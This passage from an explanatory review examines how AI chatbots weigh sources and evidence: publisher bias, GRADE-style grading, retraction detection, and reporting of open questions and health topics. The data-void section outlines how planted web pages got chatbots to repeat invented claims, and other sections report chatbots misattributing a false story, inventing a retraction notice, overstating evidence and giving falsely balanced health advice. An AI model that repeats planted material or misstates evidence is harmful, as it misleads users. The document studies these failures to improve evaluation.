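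Models also favour some real publishers over others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) showed 12 models two versions of a story with the same meaning, each labelled with a different news outlet, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They did the same with scientific journals and online shops. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another. Some preferences were sensible. For example, models chose a paper labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision.

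Some of the models' preferences were hard to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on the social network X, which suggests it didn't connect the two. Some models interpreted an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing between stories. Asking a chatbot which sources it trusts is therefore a poor way to find out which it will use. Khan and colleagues also told models to disregard the source, but this had little effect.

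Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, looked for the same tendency in real searches for products, hotels and research papers. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests and compared results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the list. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas. The researchers also compared pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other. When a model picked only one of the two, it chose the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, but only 2% of the time if the sites were reversed.

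The site's name partly explained the models' choices. When Song and colleagues swapped the sources of two research papers without changing the titles or text, models chose a paper 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it was attributed to the source they favoured. They also created a new preference by training three models on choices between products in which an invented shop supplied the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product in 70% to 75% of cases where both products were equally good.

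Like a reputation, a preference of this kind summarises past experience and saves effort. It will often favour the better source, since publishers with good records tend to produce better work. It fails when a good publisher makes a mistake or an obscure one has better evidence. Song and colleagues measured whether a result met the user's requirements, not whether it was true, so their 68% doesn't show how often a model would prefer a false claim from a famous source.

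### Data voids and planted pages

All these methods assume there are several sources to choose from. A data void is a topic with so little reliable material online that a few pages can dominate the search results. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, demonstrated the problem in 2026 by publishing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that chatbots soon repeated the claim. Futurism reported that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results repeated it, but Claude did not. Germain's page had no competition because, as Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted, almost nobody had ever searched for the subject.

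Guerra, Jobe and colleagues turned this kind of stunt into an experiment in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published in October 2026. They invented 56 harmless topics in health, law, business, politics and technology, and put one page about each online. They collected 504 answers by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and took the pages down afterwards.

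The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only 40 of the 149 answers that used its content (26.8%) included a warning, such as a remark that no other source confirmed it. About 22% of all answers therefore repeated invented material without a warning.

Users could do little to avoid the planted page, because the three chatbots did not differ reliably in how often it appeared, and a sceptical question lowered the rate only slightly, if at all. Warnings were more common when the question was sceptical. Among answers that used the planted content, ChatGPT added a warning to 54% when the question was sceptical and 21% when it was neutral. For Gemini, the figures were 29% and 6%.

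Every question behind the 31% average contained the invented term or claim, as it might if somebody had heard a rumour and wanted to look it up. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often chatbots repeat planted material in ordinary use. It also depends on where the researchers put their pages. Pages that search engines had little chance of finding never appeared in an answer, and without them the rate was 42%.

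Neither way of scoring sources deals well with a planted page. Domain ratings usually don't cover new sites, and under the method of Vykopal and colleagues, a page on an unrated site would be left out of the calculation. A planted page on an established site benefits from that site's reputation. Under a page rubric, the page would probably lose points for its author and owner but could score well on relevance, freshness and layout. The best warning sign is that no independent source mentions the subject, but an evaluator who grades pages one at a time can't see that.

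Data voids may also explain some of the propaganda that chatbots cite. Researchers had worried that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with false stories. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of this in a small test. They concluded that chatbots can cite Kremlin-linked sites because no credible source has covered the subject. The two explanations are compatible, since flooding the web would work best where there is little else to find.

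Chatbots do much better when reliable coverage exists. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test it ran with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time, meaning that the answer challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

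Search engines also failed to challenge the stories more often than the chatbots did, even though a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Thirty questions are too few to rank the chatbots. Google correctly objected that such questions are rare in normal use, but people who do ask them can still be misled.

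The chatbots' answers linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search results did, even though most of the answers were right. Some of those links probably led to the false story the answer was refuting. A domain rating would count such a link against the chatbot, although a reader may be better off seeing where the story came from. However, state-aligned sources were more common in Claude's failed answers, so they may sometimes have contributed to the failures.

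A chatbot can also make a false story seem credible by attributing it to a reputable source. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI replied that the claim came from the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, but pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Looking up *Le Point* in a list of ratings would only have made the story seem more credible.

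## Judging how strong a study is

Even a reputable publisher can publish a weak study, so an evaluator also has to judge the study itself. Medicine has the most developed rules for judging studies, and most tests of whether chatbots can do it use medical research.

### How experts grade evidence

The standard method is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Reviewers gather the studies that measured one outcome, such as pain or deaths, and rate their certainty in the combined result as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so in the same review they may rate the evidence on pain as moderate and the evidence on side effects as very low.

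Randomised trials start with a grade of high because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike in other respects. Observational studies, in which researchers only record what people did, usually start at low because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. Reviewers then check for problems under five headings and lower the grade by one or two levels for each serious one.

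They can also raise it, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is mainly observational, for example, but the effect is very large and increases with the number of cigarettes smoked.

Suppose two randomised trials have tested whether a tablet prevents night-time leg cramps. In the small trial, 3 of the 20 people who took the tablet had cramps, compared with 11 of the 20 who didn't. The staff knew which group each new patient would join, and the patients knew what they were taking. The larger trial used a dummy tablet and kept staff and patients from knowing who was in which group. Cramps affected 114 of the 300 people on the real tablet and 120 of the 300 on the dummy. The tablet appears to cut the risk by 73% in the small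 trial and by 5% in the larger one.

A common way to combine trials is to weight each one by its precision. The larger trial then gets 97% of the weight, and the combined risk with the tablet is 0.91 times the risk without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 0.75 to 1.11. If 40 people in 100 would otherwise have cramps, the tablet might prevent 10 cases or cause 4. Reviewers could grade this evidence as follows:

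| Reason to lower the grade | What reviewers ask | Leg cramp example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could the way the researchers ran the studies have distorted the result? | Serious in the small trial, which has only 3% of the weight. No change. |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree without a good explanation? | They disagree, but the small trial's flaws probably explain it. No change. |
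| Indirectness | Do the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question? | No change. |
| Imprecision | Does the confidence interval include effects that would lead to different decisions? | Yes. Lower by one level. |
| Publication bias | Are unfavourable results likely to be missing? | No sign of unpublished trials. No change. |

The final rating for the evidence is moderate, and a fair summary is that the tablet probably makes little or no difference. If the small trial were the only one, reviewers might lower the rating by one level for bias and two for imprecision, to very low.

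GRADE still leaves room for judgment. Another reviewer might doubt that the small trial's flaws explain the disagreement, and reduce the grade to low. But both reviewers have to record their reasons, so a reader can see where they differ.

Researchers have also adapted the method to other fields. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of machine-learning research, gave comparisons of performance a starting rating of low because the studies were observational and their authors had chosen their own baselines. The final ratings were all low or very low.

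### Models with the same studies as the experts

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave models the studies that expert reviewers had used and compared the models' conclusions with the reviewers'. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how a treatment compares with an alternative on one outcome, and the possible answers are higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. The 24 models received each study's full text if its licence allowed and its abstract if not, so wrong answers could not be due to a failed search.

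All of the models tested are now old. The best, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% right, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Models that reason step by step did not consistently do better than those that don't, and further training on medical texts usually made the results worse.

The models were more accurate when the evidence was more certain. They did worst on questions where the reviewers had concluded that the effect was uncertain, an answer the models rarely chose. These questions rest mostly on weak evidence, which probably explains much of the link between certainty and accuracy.

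The test is also lenient about uncertainty. If reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the right answer was simply "lower", so a model could score full marks without detecting that the evidence was weak.

Accuracy also depended on how many of the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 got 92% right when all of them agreed and 41% when none did. Part of this difference comes from the method, which used DeepSeek V3's own answers to measure agreement. The model answered each question from one study at a time, and a study counted as agreeing if that answer matched the review's. When every study agreed, the model had therefore already reached the right answer from each one. Other models showed the same trend, so the method can't explain all of the difference.

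Every model gave a wrong answer when asked whether schools that tested pupils and staff daily after contact with COVID-19 had more infections than schools that sent them home for ten days. The only study was a trial, and the Cochrane reviewers judged its result inconclusive. Many test results for staff were missing, which is a reason to lower the grade for risk of bias under GRADE, and the confidence interval was wide, which is a reason to lower it for imprecision. DeepSeek V3 quoted the interval, from 0.75 to 1.22, and answered "no difference". That interval is compatible with 25% fewer infections or 22% more, so the trial had not shown that the two policies were equal. The model also quoted the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

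A chatbot can also judge evidence badly by being too cautious. In another case, two studies of drainage after surgery seemed to conflict, and DeepSeek V3 answered that the effect was uncertain. The reviewers had combined the studies' numbers and found no significant difference.

Polzak and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the model to summarise each study's design and population, grade the study using a table that ran from systematic reviews of randomised trials down to expert opinion, and then answer from the summaries. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%, and accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence.

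The result is weaker evidence against grading procedures than it may seem. The table ranked studies mainly by design, and the prompt had no separate questions about missing data, wide confidence intervals or disagreement between studies. In the COVID-19 example, labelling the study as a randomised trial would have made it look more convincing. The prompt also changed two things at once. Besides grading the studies, the model wrote its final answer from its own summaries instead of the studies themselves, and it may have left out important numbers.

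### Results from newer models

Later studies show that models still have difficulty grading evidence, and that finding an existing review helps a great deal. These studies use different tasks from MedEvidence, so they can't show how much scores on it would have risen.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested GPT-5 on the conclusions of 8,533 Cochrane abstracts without giving it any sources. GPT-5 got 67.8% of the conclusions right but chose the correct one of five evidence-quality levels only 38.8% of the time. Wang and Chen used GPT-4o to write the questions and reference answers. They checked 100 by hand and found 86% fully consistent with the abstract, so some of GPT-5's apparent errors may be faults in the answer key.

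The researchers then retested GPT-5 on questions it had got wrong. It answered 79% correctly when given the abstract of the right review, 23% when given up to three other abstracts from a PubMed search, and 10% when given a random abstract. The right abstract already contains the reviewers' conclusion, so the 79% measures how well GPT-5 can read an assessment rather than make one.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) found a similar gap when models did their own searching. Four open-weight models answered 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. When the models could find the review, their average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1. On a subset of 40 questions, Gumus hid the review and limited the search to earlier studies, and the scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. When the review was available, 2.3% of answers failed if the model had read it, compared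 with 29.8% if the model had never retrieved it. Questions that were easier to search for may also have been easier to answer, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because scores also fell when Gumus hid the reviews.

Even among models that could find the review, 19% to 33% of answers used wording that did not match the grade, and the mismatched wording was usually too strong. The exact scores are provisional because Gumus drafted the marking scheme alone and a language model applied it.

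The much larger models from the leading companies also do poorly without the review. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) blocked models' access to Cochrane's conclusions and had them write their own from the open web. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1, which combined the share of the answer's facts that the review supported with the share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the answer covered. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. True statements that the review didn't mention lowered the score, so it doesn't measure how often the model's statements were false.

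Jung and colleagues also read 20 records of how the models had worked. In 18, the model made mistakes when combining the evidence, for example by overstating evidence that was "very uncertain" or by inventing an effect size. Only six had problems with the search or the choice of sources, so better searching alone would leave most of these errors in place.

Models have some ability to weigh experimental results. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave results from biology experiments to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude would rate the supported one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT about 74%. But their probabilities were so badly scaled that, on a standard measure of accuracy, they did not clearly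 beat answering 50% every time.

The probabilities were too low on average, the opposite of the overconfidence in the medical tests. Training a smaller model on this task improved both the ranking and the scale of its probabilities. When the researchers trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept the right scale but lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. So a developer could probably train a model to express uncertainty more accurately, but that would not give it the knowledge needed to judge studies in an unfamiliar field.

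### Grades that models state and grades in their activations

A model might contain useful information about the strength of evidence that doesn't appear in its answers. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested this on 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Tayebi Arasteh recorded each model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it handles a text, while it processed short medical claims. A simple classifier was then trained to predict each claim's evidence grade from these activations. Separately, Tayebi Arasteh prompted the models to state the grade as high, moderate, low or very low.

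The classifier's median score for telling grades apart was 71.8, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It worked to some extent for every model. The grades the models stated were right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four grades, and had almost no correlation with the real grades. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt didn't help. Without examples, six of the 22 models gave no usable grades.

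The models' activations seem to have reflected mostly the vocabulary of the claims. In Tayebi Arasteh's checks, a classifier that saw only the words of the claims scored 78.9, better than the one that used activations, and combining the two was worse than using the words alone. These results weaken the case that the models register how strong the evidence is but fail to report it.

The signal did not carry over to other grading systems either. The claims came with grades from three systems, and a classifier trained on two of them scored 52.0 on the third, about the same as guessing. Scores across medical topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease, with a median of 58.0. The high scores were on topics whose claims came from a single source, whose style the classifier could recognise.

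The way the study assigned grades also makes the models' failure less surprising. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 came from Trialstreamer, an automatic database of randomised trials. Tayebi Arasteh sorted these trials by an automatic score for risk of bias and labelled the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low, so none could be graded high. A model that saw only one sentence about a trial's result could not work out where the trial fell in that ranking.

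The comparison with 25% is also misleading, because 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low". Always answering "low" would have been right slightly more often than the classifier, whose median accuracy was 47%. The score of 71.8 is better evidence that the activations contain some information, since a constant answer would score 50 on that measure.

The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can grade a trial it has read. But it gives designers a reason not to ask a model to rate evidence based only on a sentence the model has just written, since a label such as "moderate evidence" would imply that the evidence had been assessed when it had not.

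### Retracted papers

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. Checking that a paper exists, supports the claim and has a reputable publisher may not reveal that the journal has retracted it.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. All the papers had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted or had concerns raised about them. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The researchers also asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and the answer was yes, or broadly positive, two thirds of the time.

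At least 44 of the 217 papers had not been retracted, so there was no retraction to mention, and the prompt asked about quality in general. In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three offline models directly whether each of 161 retracted papers had been retracted. All had been withdrawn before October 2023, early enough for the retractions to appear in the models' training text. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%.

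The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Given the full text of sound papers, they called only 0.11% retracted, excluding the many answers that Thelwall couldn't score. Their explanations were much less reliable. One model wrote a complete retraction notice for a sound mathematics paper, with charges of plagiarism and a reference to a journal that had never published it.

Chatbots were more likely to wrongly label a paper as retracted when its author had many other retractions. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. Another 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots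 identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts. The difference suggests that they were partly guessing from his reputation.

Three months later, the researchers questioned seven of the chatbots again. Some answers had changed, and the chatbots now described some papers as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless in practice because the user still has to look up the paper.

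A general request to look for flaws doesn't solve the problem, because a model that reports clear errors in nearly every paper doesn't help a reader choose between them. Thelwall asked his three models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. Depending on the journal, Gemma 3 reported them in 97% to 100% of articles and GPT-OSS in 58% to 95%. Thelwall looked at 30 articles and found only two with plausible problems, both too complex for him to be sure.

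The best remedy is to look up the paper's status in a database, because a journal can retract a paper years after a model was trained. Models can usually use this information once they have it. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set turned out to have been retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED:". When given the full text, the three models reported the retraction in eight of nine cases.

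### Comparing a paper with its plan

Some weaknesses can't be seen in the paper itself. Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to record its plan, including the main outcome they will measure, in a public registry. If the result is disappointing, they may report a different outcome as if it had been the planned one. A reader can detect this only by comparing the paper with the registration or the protocol (the detailed plan of the trial).

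Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, describe a system that makes this comparison in four stages:

1. Fixed rules collect the paper, its registration and protocol, its funding records, and any retraction or correction notices.
2. Language models extract facts such as the main outcome and the number of participants. Each fact must come with a link to the passage that supports it, or the system marks it as unavailable.
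3. Kurate scores the paper on eight dimensions, including statistical power, selective reporting and measurement validity, and converts the total to a grade from A to F.
4. A separate set of checks looks for problems serious enough to exclude the paper whatever its grade, such as compromised randomisation. The final decision is to include the paper, exclude it or flag it.

Vowels and Cummins demonstrate this on SPRINT, an influential trial that compared two targets for blood pressure in people at high risk of heart disease. It received an A, with a score of 0.92 out of 1. The table gives some of the details:

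| Dimension | Registered plan | Published paper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical power | 9,250 participants | 9,361 participants and a power calculation | 1.00 |
| Preregistration | Submitted ten or eleven days before the trial began | Gives the same registration number | 1.00 |
| Selective reporting | A combined count of heart attacks, strokes and related events | Same main outcome, early stopping disclosed | 1.00 |
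| Causal identification | Two treatment groups, little detail on blinding | Clear random assignment, less clear blinding | 0.67 |

A reader who disagrees with the 0.67 can check the passages it is based on, which is an advantage over a chatbot's general verdict that a trial is "high quality". But a famous, well-documented trial is easy to grade, and one A doesn't show how well the grading works.

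Vowels and Cummins tested only how well Kurate extracts facts, using 60 documents that experts had already labelled. Kurate matched the experts on 91% of items in trial protocols and 79% in published results. It did worst on some of the details needed to judge precision. It found the right confidence interval 63% of the time and the justification for the sample size in only 57% of published papers.

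Nobody has yet compared Kurate's scores, grades or decisions with those of experts. Its results on 4,347 medical papers give some reason for caution, because it excluded more than half of them, including 72 of the 280 papers with an A. The exclusion checks are separate from the grade, so a reader who saw only the A would be misled.

Newer papers also got much better grades, with 71% of those from 2020 to 2026 receiving a C or better, compared with 4.3% of those from before 2000. Trials may have improved, but Vowels and Cummins note that registrations and protocols have also become easier to find. An old trial could therefore get a poor grade partly because its registration or protocol isn't online. Kurate grades single papers, whereas GRADE covers all the evidence on an outcome, so an A in Kurate is not equivalent to high certainty in GRADE.

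### Procedures and documents

Strong evidence supports giving a model the right documents. GPT-5 corrected most of its earlier mistakes when given the right review, and offline models that had missed most retractions detected the word "RETRACTED" in a title. But longer documents can overload weaker models. In MedEvidence, some of the least accurate models did better with abstracts alone, though the best models usually benefited from the full text.

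The evidence for giving a chatbot a procedure is mixed, and the results seem to depend largely on how specific the questions are. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) reports that models and human appraisers agreed more often after researchers rewrote unclear checklist items. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models performed as well as experts on structured questions about cancer research but still needed to improve at criticizing methods and detecting contradictions. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) found models too unreliable to check trial reports on their own against CONSORT, the standard list of what such reports should include.

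It is better to ask a model "Did the main outcome change after registration?" than "Is this a good study?", because the first question has a definite answer that a reader can check against the registration and the published paper. It is less clear whether a series of such answers produces a sound grade. Researchers could find out with an experiment that none of the studies here ran. They would have one model grade the same trials with and without a detailed checklist, and with and without the registrations, then compare its grades with those of independent experts.

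Agreement between models is a poor substitute for that test. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for writing clinical guidelines, has two AI agents grade the evidence separately and sends their disagreements to experts. This should catch some errors, but not errors that both agents make. In Thelwall's follow-up, all three models missed the same 125 of the 161 retracted papers. A system that called in an expert only when the models disagreed would have missed all 125 too.

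For now, the safest design is to look for a recent systematic review and report its grade along with its conclusion. If there isn't one, the system can check each study for retraction, extract the facts under each GRADE heading and link each fact to its source passage. It can then propose a grade, but it should label the grade as its own estimate and show which facts led to it, so that someone with the relevant training can correct it.

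## Reporting contested and thin evidence

A chatbot can find sound studies, grade each one correctly, and still misreport the state of knowledge. It may present a weak position as equal to a strong one, describe researchers as agreeing when they don't, or make an unanswered question sound largely settled because someone has studied a similar one.

### Open questions that sound answered

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested whether models tell researchers plainly when nobody has studied a question. Zyskind took 40 questions from papers newly accepted by the Conference on Language Modeling. The papers came out after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. Reviewers had accepted the papers as new, so the correct reply to "Has this been studied?" was no.

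Each model answered every question twice, in separate sessions. For the ordinary answer, it searched the literature and advised a researcher about to start a project. For the forced answer, it received the papers it had found and had to reply yes or no. Two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, labelled each ordinary answer "studied", "open" or "hedged". An answer counted as hedged if it called the question partly studied, left its status unclear, or called it open while saying that earlier work had covered most of it. The reporting gap is the share of forced answers that were "no" minus the share of ordinary answers labelled "open".

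| Model | Forced answers that were "no" | Ordinary answers labelled "open" | Reporting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

GPT-6 Astra therefore judged 39 of the 40 questions correctly but plainly called only three of them open. A small gap isn't always good. Opus has the same gap as Luna partly because Opus wrongly judged that 22% of the questions had already been studied.

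One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open" and cited a paper on simulating users' privacy decisions. That paper tested other privacy settings and used far more of each user's history. In its forced answer, Sol said no and put the probability of an earlier study at 30%.

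The models were much clearer about questions that somebody had already answered. When Zyskind supplied the paper that answered a question, 88% to 100% of ordinary answers stated plainly that the question had been studied.

### The effect of the closest paper

To find out what causes the hedging, Zyskind took questions that published papers had answered and changed one or two core parts of each, such as the method or the outcome, until searches found no answer. The models received each altered question with four papers, the one that had answered the original question and three others on the same topic. When Zyskind replaced only the paper that had answered the original question with another on the same topic, hedged answers fell from 61% to 33% across the six models, and from 70% to 18% for Astra.

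The change was much smaller for the Claude models, probably because they remembered most of the removed papers. Across all six models, the replacement reduced hedging by 47 points when the model didn't remember the missing paper and by 14 when it did. A misleading document may therefore still affect the answer after a developer filters it out of the search results.

Models also overstated what the closest papers had done. On the conference questions, they said 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in just one core part. Astra checked these descriptions independently and found 34 of them wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions, so the problem was mostly in how they wrote the answer.

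Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers, and found that more capable models had larger reporting gaps (a correlation of 0.81 between the gap and a model's score on a public index of capability). Part of this is arithmetic, because a weak model that wrongly judges open questions to be studied can't have a large gap. But the more capable models also called the conference questions open less often in their ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.75), which arithmetic doesn't explain. Stronger models recall more papers, but allowing for this barely changed the result, and the cause is still unknown.

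### Building the answer from separate judgments

Zyskind's fix uses a template, instead of the model, to set the final wording. The answer begins with the model's forced judgment, then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's separate check of that paper. Other papers follow as related work. The template raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open from 8% to 95%. When all six models received the same papers, their combined share rose from 52% to 92%.

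A template that opens with the judgment will almost inevitably score well on a test of whether the answer states the judgment, so comparing it with simpler fixes is more informative. Telling the models to give their judgment first raised the share of plainly open answers only from 52% to 63%, because the paragraphs that followed made the question sound partly answered again. Changing the request, which any user can do, worked far better. For 30 other open questions, Zyskind asked which published studies had addressed the question and what they had found. Astra's share of plainly open answers rose from 3% to 80%, compared with 83% for the template. The most natural wording, "Is this research question novel?", was the worst of those tested, producing gaps of 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet.

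The study has several weaknesses. Two models labelled the answers and agreed 87% of the time, and a third model settled their disagreements. Some hedged answers may also have been fair, since a careful colleague might well tell a researcher that earlier work had covered much of the ground. Zyskind checked 43 descriptions, but more answers than that failed to call a question open, so errors in those descriptions can't account for every such answer.

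Models also stood in for the researchers who would read the advice. They recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work after 23% of the plainly open answers and 84% of the others, but recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. After the repair, the overall share of recommendations to explain the difference fell from 70% to 39% with one pair of models as readers, but hardly changed with another pair (52% before, 49% after). Nobody has tested whether hedged answers lead real researchers to abandon good projects.

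Most of the questions were about machine learning, and all of them asked whether research existed, which is a narrower question than those in a public dispute. The same error could easily occur on other subjects. Someone who asks whether a supplement prevents dementia might get an answer based on a trial of memory scores in healthy students, worded as if the trial had nearly settled the question. But Zyskind's percentages don't show how often that happens.

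Cattan and colleagues also found that a separate judgment helped, in their case on more ordinary questions. Experts sorted search results by how the pages disagreed, and the researchers tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded suitably. Where the pages held conflicting opinions or findings, only 36% of its answers summarised the dispute neutrally. The others gave one view alone or strongly favoured one, which overstates agreement. The share rose to 73% when the model named the type of disagreement before answering. Where the pages agreed, the model often hedged unnecessarily, and naming the type first didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and it picked the right type only 65% of the time.

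### False balance in health answers

Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues tested chatbots' answers about health in a study that *BMJ Open* published in April 2026. In February 2025 they put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers, paying particular attention to false balance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

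CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that researchers rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, worse on stem cells, and worst on athletic performance and nutrition. This may be because medical bodies have published clear, widely repeated statements about vaccines, while much of the writing on diet and training comes from people with something to sell. The study can't confirm this, because the questions on each subject may also have differed in difficulty.

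Chatbots gave a typical example of false balance when asked about alternatives to chemotherapy. According to HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice*, they often warned that the alternatives were unproven but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some directed users to clinics that offered these treatments. The warning is accurate, the clinics exist, and every sentence in such an answer could have a source, but a frightened patient could still come away with a list of places to go instead of hospital.

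The form of the question greatly affected the quality of the answers. Open-ended questions, which usually called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A chatbot asked for alternatives tends to provide a list even if nothing belongs on it, much as models invent references when asked for them. Only Meta AI refused any questions, one on anabolic steroids and one on alternative cancer treatments. Otherwise the chatbots answered confidently and with few caveats.

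Tiller and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that would push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have made problems look more common than they are. Tiller argues that real users ask leading questions too, since someone who already believes in raw milk will word the question accordingly. That is a good reason to include leading questions, but without neutral versions of them for comparison, the study can't show how much the wording contributed to the problems it found.

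The models are also nearly two years old. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer ones on ordinary questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, none of them from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. Wrist injuries attract less misinformation than cancer, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether chatbots have improved. Leading questions still cause errors. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on same-day news in February 2026 and found that they became much less reliable when the question contained a slightly false premise.

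A user's doubt may affect a chatbot's answers less than one would expect. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, gave three small open models the same questions on climate change, vaccines and evolution, with the user sounding neutral, concerned or sceptical. Cheon counted phrases in the answers that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged or suggested two equal sides. None of the models moved towards false balance. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used nearly three times as many consensus phrases with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one.

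But the same model's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. In a five-turn conversation about climate change with an increasingly sceptical user, it corrected myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly. Counting phrases is a crude measure, and these models are far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots. The results are mainly a warning to evaluators that a model that scores well on one subject or question may not score well on another.

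### Political questions and who judges them

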